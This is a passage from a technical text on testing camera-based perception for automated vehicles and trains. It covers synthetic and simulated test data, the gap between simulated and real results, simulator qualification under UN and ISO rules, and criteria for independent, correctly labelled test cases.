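The researchers first interviewed experts about the situations the excavator would encounter. They turned the answers into requirements, and the requirements into parameters with ranges and dependencies. Their method can divide each range into classes of values that should affect the detector in the same way, and test one value from each class. In the version they built, a program draws the values uniformly at random and writes each test case to a file. A game engine then uses the file to build the scene and simulate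 the excavator's cameras and lidar. The lidar model sends out virtual beams and can include noise.

Generating a scene in the simulator took less than a second, while setting up a new scene with the real excavator and barrels took 5 to 30 minutes. The simulator's time leaves out the work of making or buying the 3D models and building the software, so the comparison overstates the simulator's advantage for the first scene but is fair for later scenes, when that work is already done.

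Schuster and colleagues showed that the data were useful for training. A detector trained on real pictures of red barrels struggled with barrels of other colours. After training on 50 synthetic datasets, its recognition score rose from around 80% to as much as 94% in trials with the real machine. They did not measure how well the generated scenes worked as tests. They also planned to use software to look for features that failed test cases share and focus the next round on those features, but were still evaluating this.

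### Altering real images

A team that already has a suitable photograph can alter it instead of building a whole scene. The simplest alterations are filters that add noise, blur the picture or darken it. They leave the street, the people and usually the labels unchanged.

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 kinds of image alteration from earlier research and kept 32. They rejected rotations and mirror effects that made driving impossible to judge, and changes made by generative models of that time, which left unrealistic colours and textures. For segmentation, they dropped every alteration that shifts or stretches the image, because each pixel's label would have had to move too.

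All the remaining kinds of alteration exposed failures in the two driver-assistance systems the researchers tested. They set the strongest level of each alteration by increasing it until they could no longer understand the scene, then going back one step. A failure at that level shows that a person can still make sense of an image that the network can't, but not that a camera will ever produce such an image. The fog filter, for example, lowers contrast and saturation, while real fog hides a pedestrian at 50 metres much more than one at 10.

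Other methods insert objects into real photographs. A program can render a 3D pedestrian with matching light and place her in the scene, or an image model can paint her in. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent based on a GPT-6 model chooses the edits. The agent receives hints about the kinds of object a detector handles badly, then adds objects or changes the weather in a real front-camera image. A second model turns the result into video for six cameras. The system produces training data, but a tester could use the same approach to search for failures. The tester would also need to check that each new object appears where the label puts it.

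### Rebuilding recorded scenes

A replayed recording is fixed, but if the team rebuilds the scene in 3D, it can move the camera, the pedestrian or the van.

Hemion and colleagues rebuilt a real crossing in the German town of Aschaffenburg in five working days. Their software can create a building from its outline alone, adding plausible windows and a roof, or follow the real building more closely if a modeller supplies the details. They had tried extracting the shapes automatically with AI, but judged the measurements too inaccurate and incomplete.

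Their software also turned recorded movements into scenarios with adjustable parameters. For a pedestrian crossing in front of the car, the parameters were the car's starting position and speed, where the pedestrian stepped out and how long they took to cross. A tester can then make the same pedestrian step out later or walk faster. The software simplifies the movements, so the scenario no longer matches the recording exactly. Staff still had to pick each vehicle and pedestrian from a library by hand, and the default sun and weather settings gave the simulated scenes different shadows and brightness from the originals.

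Newer methods skip most of the modelling. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs, and a program adjusts the blobs until images rendered from them match the camera recording. The rendered images can look like photographs from positions near the original camera path, but they get worse further away. The program also has no data on anything the camera never saw, such as the pavement behind a parked van, so a tester who removes the van needs some other way to fill in that pavement.

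The method also reveals inconsistencies in a video. Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) used it in *WorldLens* to rebuild scenes from AI-generated driving videos. For some generators, the scenes were full of floating debris when viewed from the side, a sign that objects had not kept a consistent shape from frame to frame.

### Images and video from learned models

A generative model can produce a driving video from a one-sentence prompt. Xiang, Rastogi and Zhang (2025) examined clips from Veo 3, Sora and Pika in *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?* and found cars that seemed to melt, contradictory lane markings and a cyclist whose bicycle kept disappearing. Newer models may do better, but a test has little value if failing to detect a bicycle that isn't in the image counts as an error.

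These clips also came without labels, so annotators had to draw boxes on every frame, which is the main work that simulation is meant to save. Xiang and colleagues built an automatic filter to remove bad clips, and it kept about half of the total. Adding unfiltered clips to real training data lowered a detector's average precision from 42.0 to 39.4, while adding filtered ones raised it to 44.5. The filter's scores correlated only weakly with human ratings (rank correlation 0.32), so passing the filter is weak evidence that a clip is good.

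The filter has another drawback for test data. It relies partly on its own object detector and tracker, so it may discard clips in which people are hard to see, which are the clips a tester most wants.

Driving world models give more control. Many generate video from a layout that specifies where the lanes and road users should be, so the labels exist before the images do. The labels are right only if the model draws each road user in the specified place. Liang and colleagues checked this indirectly by taking perception models trained on real data and running them on videos from six generators. The detection score was 44.7% on real data, 33.2% on the best generator's videos and 22.0% on the worst's. The tracking score fell further, from 36.3% on real data to at most 15.3% on generated videos, which matters for a requirement that limits misses over consecutive frames.

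Looking realistic to people did not guarantee a high detection score. OpenDWM had the lowest detection score but received the highest realism ratings from human raters, though these averaged only 2.76 out of 10. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) reports a better result with another generator and detector. The detector reached 82% of its real-data performance when tested on a generated copy of the nuScenes validation set. *InstaDrive* (2026) describes a similar check. In all these comparisons, a lower score may mean that the detector failed or that the generator drew the scene wrongly, and a tester has to look at the images to find out which.

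### Test images from written requirements

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) generates test images from requirements written in plain language. One requirement is that the driving software must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The generated images show such a vehicle, and the software passes if it does not accelerate.

When given the first half of a requirement, an ordinary image generator produced cars driving the wrong way and views from the wrong height. The researchers therefore tagged existing images with the terms in the requirements, selected those that matched the first half, and trained a small add-on to the generator on them. They did this separately for each requirement, which took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor for the driving images.

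The main experiments covered 19 requirements for handwritten digits, faces and driving. Automatic classifiers judged that 91.9% of the images overall, and 82.3% of the driving images, matched their requirement. The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements. The driving software often didn't slow down for a red light, but in the failed images that people inspected, the light was far down the road, so the requirement needed a distance limit.

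Mozumder and colleagues report false positive rates below 11.5%, but these are shares of all tests, including those that passed. A developer cares more about the share of failures that are false. One requirement was that the software accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead. People checked 30 of the failed images, and all 30 had a vehicle within 10 metres, so those failures were false. The reported rate was only 11.3% because most tests had passed. After the researchers changed the training images, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that failure was also false.

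The method would need more work before it could test the crossing detector. The software in the driving experiment outputs steering and acceleration, so a rule such as "must not accelerate" is enough to check it. A pedestrian detector has to place each person within 50 centimetres, and a sentence does not give the true position to compare with. The driving images also imitate the CARLA simulator pictures used as training data, and their variety closely follows that of the originals, so they are unlikely to contain a condition that the originals lack.

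### What simulation costs

VALERIE's renderer took 10 to 15 minutes per image, so one server would take two to three years to produce an hour of video at 30 images a second. The excavator's game engine produced 20 images a second and would take an hour and a half to produce the same number, although the connection to the excavator's software carried only about five a second. Labeling that hour of video by hand would take one person about a year.

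A team that wants physically accurate light should therefore render few images. The 8,400 images of the grid would take one server two to three months, while the 70 or so that cover every pair would take less than a day. Adding servers would shorten the wait but would not reduce the total computing time.

The 3D models are the other large expense. A team can reuse them in every later test, so the first scenes cost much more than later ones, but the team may be tempted to keep using the same few pedestrian models.

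### Impossible scenes and missing factors

If a program samples each parameter independently, some scenes will make no sense. The sun may be high at six in the morning, or a pedestrian may overlap a van. VALERIE's scene generator checks that objects don't overlap. Hemion and colleagues found that inconsistent values could make simulated vehicles collide by accident, and suggested giving the vehicles a driver model that avoids collisions. The vehicles may then deviate from the speeds and positions the tester chose, so the test record should contain what actually happened.

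Rules meant to exclude impossible scenes can also exclude real ones. For example, a rule that forbids rain while the sun is shining excludes sun showers, in which a low sun can reflect off a wet road.

Varying a simulator's parameters cannot reveal a weakness to something the simulator leaves out. For example, a rain parameter may add falling drops but leave the road dry and the lens clean. The detector may then pass tests in "heavy rain" that don't include the reflections that would confuse it. Similarly, a simulator with a snow parameter but only pedestrians in bright coats would have produced thousands of snowy images, none showing a pedestrian like the two that Gauerhof's detector kept missing.

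## Whether simulated test results hold in the real world

In a rendered street scene from VALERIE, a detector missed a 3D model of a doctor in white hospital clothes. The rendered images alone can't show whether the detector would also miss a real doctor or only struggles with how the renderer draws white cloth.

The reality gap is the difference between what a simulated test shows and what the corresponding real test would show. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways in which it can spoil a verdict. If the simulator is easier than reality, the detector passes the simulated test and fails on the road, which gives the team false confidence. If the simulator itself causes the failure, the test raises a false alarm. (This is a wrong verdict about the detector, and differs from the detector's own false alarms.)

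If a detector fails on a simulated scene that it would handle correctly in the real world, the team may needlessly collect hundreds of pictures of, for example, people in white coats and retrain the detector on them. The team can discover this mistake by checking the failure with a real camera. It is more dangerous when a detector passes in simulation but would fail in the real world, and this error is harder to notice because nobody has a reason to recheck a scene that the detector passed.

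### Four kinds of agreement

People who call a simulator realistic may mean quite different things.

| What agrees | Usual check | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The look of the images | People rate them | How a network responds to them |
| Image or feature statistics | A distance between two sets of images | How well a network performs |
| Average scores | The miss rate on each set | Which scenes the detector fails |
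| Failures on matched scenes | Pass or fail for each real and simulated pair | Results in scenes that nobody matched |

Looking real to people is weak evidence that simulated test results will hold in the real world. In the WorldLens comparison, human raters found the video generator OpenDWM the most realistic, but it also had the lowest detection score. A generative model that makes rendered images look more like photographs can even make them worse as test data. Hagn (2024), in *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, describes models that adapt synthetic images to the style of Cityscapes. The recording car's Mercedes star is visible in Cityscapes, and the models add one to the synthetic images too. The star isn't included in the labels, so an error near it is hard to trace to its cause.

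Statistical measures of image similarity can also be misleading. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) is computed by passing two sets of images through a network trained on everyday photographs and comparing the resulting features. A low FID means the features are similar. In Hagn's segmentation experiments, however, a network trained on the synthetic dataset with the lower FID did worse on real images than one trained on a dataset with a higher FID.

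Average scores come closer to what a tester needs, but they can agree by accident. Suppose a team stages 100 scenes in reality, rebuilds all of them in a simulator and gets these (invented) results:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 82 | 8 |
| Fails in simulation | 8 | 2 |

The detector failed 10% of the scenes both in simulation and in reality, so the average scores agree perfectly. The verdicts on individual scenes agree in 84 of the 100 cases, but two unrelated sets of ten failures would agree in about 82. Of the 90 scenes that the detector passed in simulation, it failed 8 in reality, or 8.9%, compared with the 10% the team would have expected without the simulator. Passing the simulated test therefore provides almost no information about whether the detector will pass a particular scene in reality.

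The value of a simulated test case as evidence depends on whether the detector would get the same result in the same scene in reality. Simulated and real results can match on average even when they differ in particular scenes. If the simulator made rain too easy and low sun too hard, the errors could cancel in the average, and the team would spend its money on low sun rather than rain.

### Running the same test in both worlds

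A matched experiment can directly check whether simulated test results hold in the real world. For the doctor, it could be cheap because the car can stand still and nobody has to step in front of it.

The team first chooses a claim to check, such as that the detector misses people in white coats at 20 metres in daylight. The car's camera records a volunteer standing at a measured position in a white coat, then makes a second recording of the same person in a dark coat. The team notes the time, the weather, the camera's position and its exposure settings, then rebuilds the street and both coats in the simulator. It runs the same version of the detector on the real and simulated images, with the same image size, confidence threshold and pass rule.

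The dark coat acts as a control. If the detector misses the simulated volunteer in both coats but finds the real one in both, the white cloth isn't the problem, and the team should look for a fault in the simulator's pedestrian or lighting. If the detector misses the volunteer in the white coat and finds them in the dark one, both in simulation and in reality, the original finding holds, at least for this person and place.

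Real and simulated runs of the same test would sometimes disagree even if the simulator were perfect. Suppose small changes in light and posture make the detector fail a difficult scene in 20% of attempts. A real run and a simulated run then disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, and so do two real runs. The team therefore has to repeat the real runs before it can attribute a disagreement to the simulator. Some simulators also give different results when the same test runs twice, which adds to the noise.

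Lambertenghi and colleagues want evaluators to give special attention to cases near the pass limit, where a tiny difference can change the verdict. The crossing detector must detect the woman at the kerb by the time the car is 50 metres away. If it first detects her at 51 metres in the simulator, it passes. If processing takes a tenth of a second longer in the real car, a car travelling at 60 km/h moves another 1.7 metres and the detector fails. A visible flaw in the simulation, such as an unrealistic sky, may not affect the verdict.

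To find scenes that pass in simulation but fail in reality, a team has to restage a random sample of the simulated passes as well as the failures. Teams are inclined to restage only the failures because they are more interesting. In the invented example, that would reveal the eight false alarms but none of the eight scenes that passed in simulation and failed in reality. If a random sample of 300 simulated passes all pass in reality, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the simulated passes are wrong. At ten minutes a run, those 300 runs take about six working days on a test track.

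When the car drives itself, the simulated and track runs also diverge, because detecting the pedestrian earlier in one run makes the car brake earlier and changes every later image. A team testing only perception can avoid this by making the simulated car and pedestrian follow the paths recorded on the track. To test whether the car stops in time, the team has to let the runs diverge and compare the outcomes.

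### Matched experiments with cameras, lidar and cars

Researchers have compared simulated and real test results at several levels, and Lambertenghi and colleagues describe the designs of some of these comparisons. Reway and colleagues compared a camera-based object detector's results on simulated and real driving footage. Huch and colleagues made a similar comparison for lidar, but controlled the scenario and the road users' movements so that a difference in the detector's results pointed to the simulated sensing as the cause. Fremont and colleagues had a real vehicle repeat scenarios they had specified in simulation, which tests the whole chain from sensor to brakes.

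Stocco and colleagues compared a small-scale car with its digital twin, a virtual copy of the car and its surroundings. Small cars are cheap to crash, so researchers can let them fail in physical tests, which is rarely possible with a full-size car and a pedestrian. Lambertenghi and colleagues, citing this experiment and one other, observe that failures found in simulation may carry over only partly to the physical vehicle. They also caution that results from a small vehicle don't automatically apply to a full-size one.

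A detector's result on a single image is the easiest to match between simulation and the real world, but it gives the least information about the car. For the crossing requirement, which concerns the detector's output, an experiment like Reway's or Huch's would be the natural starting point, provided the researchers report the verdict for each scene and not just the two averages.

### Hagn's measure of the gap

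Hagn, who worked on VALERIE at Intel Labs, wanted to express the gap between synthetic and real images as a single number, so that a computer could use it to improve the simulator automatically. The measure is based on how well a segmentation network performs on real images after training on synthetic ones. Each image's score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which here compares pixels instead of boxes and averages over classes such as road and person.

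The calculation has three steps. Hagn trains one network on real Cityscapes images and another of the same design on synthetic images. Both networks then process the Cityscapes validation images, which gives two histograms of scores per image. The discrepancy is the earth mover's distance between the histograms, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other if each histogram were a heap of soil:

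discrepancy = earth mover's distance (scores after real training, scores after synthetic training)

The distance can be large even when the averages are equal. If the network trained on real data scores 60 on half of the images and 90 on the other half, and the network trained on synthetic data scores 75 on every image, both average 75. But every score has to move by 15 points to turn one histogram into the other, so the distance is 15.

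To check that the histogram reflects the training data and not chance, Hagn trained several networks on Cityscapes from different random starting weights. A standard statistical test found no significant difference between any two of their histograms (every *p*-value was above 0.95). This shows that random starting weights have little effect on the histogram's shape. It does not support Hagn's conclusion that only the training dataset determines the shape, because all the networks had the same architecture and another one could have produced a different shape.

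Hagn then used the measure to tune the model that adds camera flaws to the rendered images. The starting values for noise, blur and the other effects came from inspecting real images by hand. A program applied them to the synthetic dataset SynPeDS, trained a network on the result and calculated the discrepancy. It then adjusted the values and repeated these steps until it reached a local optimum or the adjustments became smaller than one millionth. Networks trained on the tuned images scored about 7% higher on Cityscapes.

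This considerable gain came from changing only the simulated camera, using a measure tied to performance. But it is incomplete evidence about test data for two reasons. First, the measure compares histograms of scores rather than scores on individual images. If one network scores 60 on a rainy street and 90 on a sunny one, and the other does the reverse, the histograms are identical and the discrepancy is zero, even though the networks fail on different streets. Second, the measure concerns training on synthetic images and testing on real ones, whereas a safety test usually takes a detector trained on real images and runs it on synthetic ones. The result depends on this direction, which is why Hagn calls the measure a discrepancy rather than a distance.

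An optimiser may also compensate for one fault by introducing another. If the cloth on the 3D pedestrians is too smooth, extra noise could raise the score without making the simulated camera any more like the real one. Matched photographs of a test chart would reveal this. The tuning loop uses the Cityscapes validation images, so a team following the method should measure the final gain on images the loop has never used.

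The gap also varies with what the network has to recognise, so a single figure for VALERIE's reality gap would be wrong for some purposes. In Hagn's experiments, a network trained on the full VALERIE dataset was less than 1% worse at recognising people in Cityscapes than one trained on Cityscapes itself. Across all classes, however, no network trained on synthetic data came close to the 82.34% achieved with real training data.

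### Simulating a particular railway line

Railways offer an unusual opportunity because a train runs on a fixed line that the simulator's builders can visit. In *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain*, Wild, Becker and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose using this to test perception for driverless trains, particularly on branch lines.

In their concept, an ordinary train with a driver and a set of sensors first records the whole line. Software extracts the track, buildings, trees and other fixed objects and turns them into a 3D map. The team divides the line into operational situations, such as open track, stations and level crossings. For each situation, it generates test cases by adding moving objects, such as a car blocking an unprotected level crossing. The team then judges the perception system for that line from the combined results for all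 the situations.

The paper is a proposal with no experiment, so it can't show how large the gap would be. Wild and colleagues do cite work by Talwar and colleagues, who used real and synthetic data from German and American maps. They found that object detection became much worse when the training and test data came from different kinds of place, for example with different lane widths, and that this mattered more than visual realism. A realistic image of an American street may therefore be a poorer test for the British crossing detector than a less realistic image of a street with the right crossing, kerbs and road signs.

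Recording the line also lets a team compare the perception system's output on recorded and rendered images at every point along the route. If the system reports a false obstacle on the rendered track near kilometre 12 but not on the recording, the simulator is probably the cause. But the recording contains no blocked level crossing, so the comparison would check only the rendered background and not the added car, which the train must detect. To check the car too, a team could park a real one on a closed crossing and record it from a stationary train, at least for a few of the crossings.

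Wild and colleagues derive nine requirements for a simulation framework, some of which would prevent false alarms. One requires simulated sensors to produce consistent data. If the camera simulation puts a car on a crossing and the radar simulation puts it two metres to the side, software that combines the sensors' data may reject a car that it would have accepted in reality. They propose connecting simulators from different suppliers through ASAM OSI, an automotive interface standard. Somebody would first have to extend the standard to cover railway objects such as signals and balises (the transponders between the rails that tell a train where it is).

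The framework must also allow for uncertainty in the sensor data and in the perception system's output. The paper describes how to turn this requirement into a pass rule for a complex perception system as an open research question. Until a team has defined such a rule, it can't use a matched experiment to check whether simulated and real-world tests give the same verdict.

### What 235 studies measured

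A literature mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues from October 2026 shows that researchers rarely compare the verdicts of simulated and real-world tests. The team searched a large scientific literature database for work on simulation and reality in testing driver assistance and automated driving. From 4,195 publications, they selected 235 studies that measure the gap between simulation and reality or try to reduce it.

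Perception is one of the two main subjects, with 105 studies, of which 56 concern cameras, 23 lidar and 10 radar. A further group of 109 studies deals with the realism of scenarios and road users. Most of that group concerns traffic or the choice of scenarios, and only 12 studies address the realism of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. (A study can count in several groups.)

Of the 235 studies, 103 only try to reduce the gap, 56 only measure it, and 76 do both. The next table shows how the studies evaluate their results. Some studies again appear in more than one row.

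| Method of evaluation | Studies |
|---|---|
| Direct or matched comparison of simulation and reality | 132 |
| Performance of the driving system or one of its components | 130 |
| Comparison of quantities or their distributions | 65 |
| Image quality or features | 24 |
| Human judgement | 21 |
| No substantive evaluation | 16 |

Most of the 132 direct comparisons don't show whether a test would have the same pass/fail result in simulation and in the real world. The category includes any direct comparison, such as one between a simulated and a measured speed curve. Only eight studies report a pass/fail rate or how often a driver had to take over. Of the 16 studies without a substantive evaluation, 15 propose a way to reduce the gap between simulation and reality but don't assess whether it works.

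The researchers also sorted the measurements into four families: what the sensors and perception deliver, how the automated driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe. About a quarter of the studies (61) use measurements from at least two families. Nine use at least three families, and three studies use all four.

These low numbers are less of a problem for claims about perception than for claims about whole vehicles. Detection results alone are enough to test a claim that a detector finds pedestrians at 50 metres. To test whether the car stops in time, somebody has to trace the effect of an inaccurate image through the detector and the braking to the outcome. Lambertenghi and colleagues say that even a study with several families of measurements may not do this, and their data don't show how many studies do.

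The mapping covers peer-reviewed work in English from 2018 onwards, so it leaves out comparisons that manufacturers don't publish. Those may well be better, but outsiders can't check. Outsiders also can't repeat much of the published work, because 188 of the 235 studies report no public code, data or other material.

Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of paired real and simulated runs, with the full table of passes and failures in both settings. They want separate figures for routine scenes and for scenes near the limit, because many easy scenes would make any simulator look good. A team most worried about false confidence could also set a stricter limit in the simulator, such as requiring detection at 55 metres instead of 50. This would produce more false alarms, which Lambertenghi and colleagues want the team to report too.

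Running more simulations doesn't replace the matching real-world test. Ten thousand rainy scenes reduce the statistical uncertainty in the simulator's result, but they don't correct an error that every scene shares, such as a road that stays dry in the rain. A second simulator helps only if its errors are different. Two simulators that use the same library of pedestrians can produce the same wrong result.

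### The UN rules on automated driving

Regulators have begun to require evidence that a simulator can be trusted. A UN regulation on driver assistance has an annex on judging the credibility of virtual toolchains, the sets of software used for simulated tests. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles include criteria for assessing results from such toolchains. Both are published in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

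Two new sets of UN rules extend the idea to automated driving in general. UN Regulation No. 185 covers the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems under an agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is its counterpart under a second agreement, which accommodates countries with other certification systems. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. They must also combine simulation with tests on a track and in real traffic.

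According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft global regulation similarly and adds that the safety management system must undergo regular independent audits, both internal and external. A manufacturer may therefore have to justify its matched experiments to an outside auditor. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) summarises a draft guidance document that explains the requirements with examples and covers the credibility of simulation.

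Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the text on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027.

According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, earlier UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual with physical tests, and call for manufacturers to justify extending the conclusion to scenarios they haven't compared. A team whose simulator matched physical tests in dry daylight scenes would have to explain why it is also accurate in heavy rain. Lambertenghi and colleagues also mention the virtual tests of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars. These tests allow idealised perception within a set procedure. The software can receive a pedestrian's true position, so a good result doesn't show whether the camera would have detected the pedestrian.

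### Qualifying a simulator under ISO/PAS 34506

In 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, a method for qualifying simulators as virtual test environments. It is the first international standard of its kind, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. Experts from the University of Warwick and Transport Canada led the work. Manufacturers can use the method to support their evidence for Regulation No. 185, but must still meet the regulation's own requirements.

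The standard qualifies a virtual test environment at three levels: its performance, its development process and its usage. For the crossing detector, performance would concern how well the simulated results match real ones, for which a table of paired verdicts would be strong evidence. The development process would concern questions such as who checked the rain model and how the makers control software changes. Usage would concern whether the team uses the simulator for suitable tests, run by people who know its limits. An excellent simulator of motorway traffic can fail on usage if somebody uses it to test the detection of half-hidden pedestrians.

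Separating the levels is sensible because a good match on 50 scenes could be luck if nobody controlled how the simulator was built, and even a carefully built simulator can simulate rain incorrectly. The principles also apply outside road traffic, and Highways News gives shipping and aviation as examples. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, an automated-driving developer that contributed to the standard, hopes the standard will expand to cover the latest simulation methods. This suggests that simulators that learn from recordings, such as driving world models, may need more detailed rules than the first edition provides.

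A qualification also goes out of date. A new version of the renderer may improve the fog and change the shadows, and a new camera or a retrained detector can make an old comparison irrelevant. Lambertenghi and colleagues want methods for working out which evidence survives such a change, so that a team doesn't have to choose between repeating every matched run and repeating none. Until then, the team could keep a fixed set of matched scenes, including several near the limit, and rerun the simulated half after every simulator update. If the detector changes, the team can also run the new one on the real recordings. If the camera changes, the team has to record the real scenes again.

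## What a new test case must satisfy

A scene that a team has recorded, filtered or simulated is a candidate test case, and it must meet admission criteria before it enters a test set used as safety evidence. Without these checks, a good detector could fail a test because the scene is mislabeled, or a poor detector could pass because the scene is nearly identical to a training image.

No standard contains an agreed list of criteria for a new test case. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, observe that ISO 21448 requires test data to approximate the real world but gives no practical guidance on collecting such data. They also know of no generally accepted definition of adequate test data. ISO/PAS 8800 lists properties of whole datasets. Abbaspour and colleagues regard the existing standards as high-level guidance that engineers still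 have to turn into measurable requirements. The table combines criteria from several works.

| A test case should | Usable threshold | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trace to a requirement or hazard | At least one named requirement | A pedestrian first visible at 20 m, when the requirement applies at 50 m |
| Be possible within the ODD | Every condition inside the limits; no agreed minimum probability | A night scene for a system that drives only by day |
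| Match the deployed sensor's data | None agreed | An image from a camera at a different height |
| Have correct ground truth and a pass rule | Label error well below the tolerance, here 50 cm | A pedestrian whom nobody labelled |
| Be independent of development data | Image-hash distance above 10; no training drive within 5 m | The next frame of a training video |
| Add information | At least one missing combination, or another stated reason | One more empty crossing in sunshine |
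| Have a documented origin and reason for selection | A complete record | A deliberately hard case that someone later counts as typical |

The two numbers for independence are the most concrete, but neither works everywhere.

### Requirement, conditions and sensor

Hawkins et al. and ISO/PAS 8800 both call for data to be traceable to a safety requirement. Anyone who proposes a test case should be able to name the requirement and say what a failure would mean for the car. If a clip looks dangerous but fits no requirement, a requirement may be missing. If so, the team should write it before adding the clip.

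Hawkins and colleagues want verification data to concentrate on difficult conditions inside the operating domain and to reveal realistic ways the model could fail. Checking each condition against the domain's limits isn't enough, because conditions that are each within limits may make no sense together. Sahu and Carlan mention that a program searching for missing combinations can suggest a sunny scene with snow and a rainbow. They recommend filtering such suggestions by how likely they are in real life and how hard they are to obtain, but set no minimum probability. A strict minimum would also remove the rare scenes needed to search for weaknesses. A scene used in that search only has to be possible, but estimating the failure rate also requires knowing how often the scene occurs.

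The sensor that recorded the data must match the one in the final system closely enough for the requirement being tested. Hawkins and colleagues allow data from a similar but not identical system if the team records why the difference doesn't matter. In their example, an experimental car moves slightly differently from the final one, and the developers assume this doesn't affect estimates of the distance to the vehicle ahead. The same assumption could be wrong for the crossing detector. Suppose the software estimates a pedestrian's distance from where her feet appear in the image, and the camera is 1.3 metres above the road. If the camera tilts a tenth of a degree more than the software assumes, the estimate at 50 metres changes by more than three metres, six times the tolerance.

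For simulated cases, the team can check a sample against matched recordings from the deployed camera and argue that the rest are similar.

### Correct labels for single cases

A wrong label can reverse the verdict on a single test case, whereas a few wrong labels hardly change the average over a large dataset. Hawkins and colleagues suggest having experts check a sample of the labels or, in an example about satellite images of bush fires, having at least three people agree on each label.

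For the crossing detector, two people could mark the pedestrian's position independently, with a third deciding if they disagree. The error remaining in the label determines which test results are conclusive. If the detector's error limit is 50 centimetres and the label may be off by up to 20, a measured error below 30 centimetres is a certain pass and one above 70 is a certain failure, but anything in between could be either.

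The team should recheck the labels in all the cases that the detector failed and in a random sample of those it passed. Rechecking only the failures finds label errors that count against the detector but leaves those that count in its favour, such as an unlabelled pedestrian that the detector also missed. The team should also set the pass rule before it sees any results.

In *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022), Song, Borg and colleagues reviewed research together with engineers at Axis Communications, which develops camera software for counting people. The engineers' most important question was how to test a dataset, including how to find wrong labels. Of 180 studies, 35 seemed relevant to that question, and five remained after closer reading. None of the five offered a technique for finding wrong labels.

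### Neighbouring frames

A test case is independent if the development data help the detector with it no more than they would in real operation. The clearest violation is splitting consecutive video frames between training and testing. If a team randomly assigns 70% of a video's frames to training and 30% to testing, there is a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) that at least one of the two frames next to a test frame is in the training data. The team can avoid this by assigning each drive entirely to training or entirely to testing.

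A perceptual hash can find near-copies that earlier checks missed. It is a short fingerprint of an image that changes little when the image changes little. The distance between two images is the number of positions where their fingerprints differ, and testers commonly treat a distance of 10 or less as a sign that the images are similar.

Some well-known datasets contain test images that are almost identical to training images. *Evaluating Train-Test Data Leakage in Automotive Image Datasets* (Babu, Staron and colleagues, 2026) compared the training and test images of six driving datasets, using hashes and neural-network features. In KITTI, 25% of the test images had an almost identical training image. The share was 5% in the Zenseact Open Dataset and close to zero in the other four, including BDD100K.

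The way a dataset is split can greatly change a detector's score. In *Impact of Image Data Splitting on the Performance of Automotive Perception Systems*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues trained the same kind of detector on an industrial dataset split in different ways. Its mean average precision was 0.943 with a split based on similarity, 0.841 with one based on frames and 0.118 with one based on objects. They consider splits by sequences from different places the most objective. Leakage between training and test data may explain only part of the difference, since each split also changes what the detector learns and which images it is tested on.

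### Repeated places

Keeping whole drives together doesn't help if several drives pass the same crossing. According to *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), 85.5% of the test samples in nuScenes and 41.9% of those in Argoverse 2 are within five metres of a training sample. Their publishers split the data by time, which keeps the same car from appearing in the same position in both parts. This is reasonable for detecting cars but not things that stay in place. Some programs that map the road from sensor data lost more than 45 points of average precision when the researchers trained and tested them in separate areas.

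In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) measured how testing near training locations affects the scores of programs that plan a car's path from sensor data. In their benchmark, 89.6% of the test scenes were within four metres of a training scene. They trained one copy of each program on the original training data and another on data from separate areas, then tested both on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had seen. The copies trained on separate areas scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100. For a program without sensors, which can't recognise a place, the difference between the two copies was only 1.5 points.

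Where the loss occurred is strong evidence that the programs had memorised places. For the program with the largest loss, the gap was 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed within five metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. The copy trained on the original data also predicted the road almost as well where no camera could see it as where the view was clear.

In an experiment with partly re-rendered scenes, Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from one program's training data and found no drop in its score. They concluded that memorised places were unlikely to explain good scores. When Poh and colleagues later repeated the experiment on original recordings, two programs lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point elsewhere. It is still unknown whether memorised places also help on re-rendered scenes.

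Pedestrians do not stay in one place, so a pedestrian detector may benefit less from having seen a place in training. It could still learn what the kerb there looks like when empty. On nuScenes, Poh and colleagues report that the average precision of object detection fell from 0.418 to 0.328 when the training and test data came from separate areas, although the two test sets contained different scenes and one may have been harder.

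Five metres is therefore a useful minimum distance, but it comes from experiments on path planning. A camera sees much further, so a scene 20 metres up the road shows many of the same houses. Separating whole districts is safer. If the makers claim that the detector works in towns it has never seen, they should keep whole towns out of the development data.

### Reused simulated scenes

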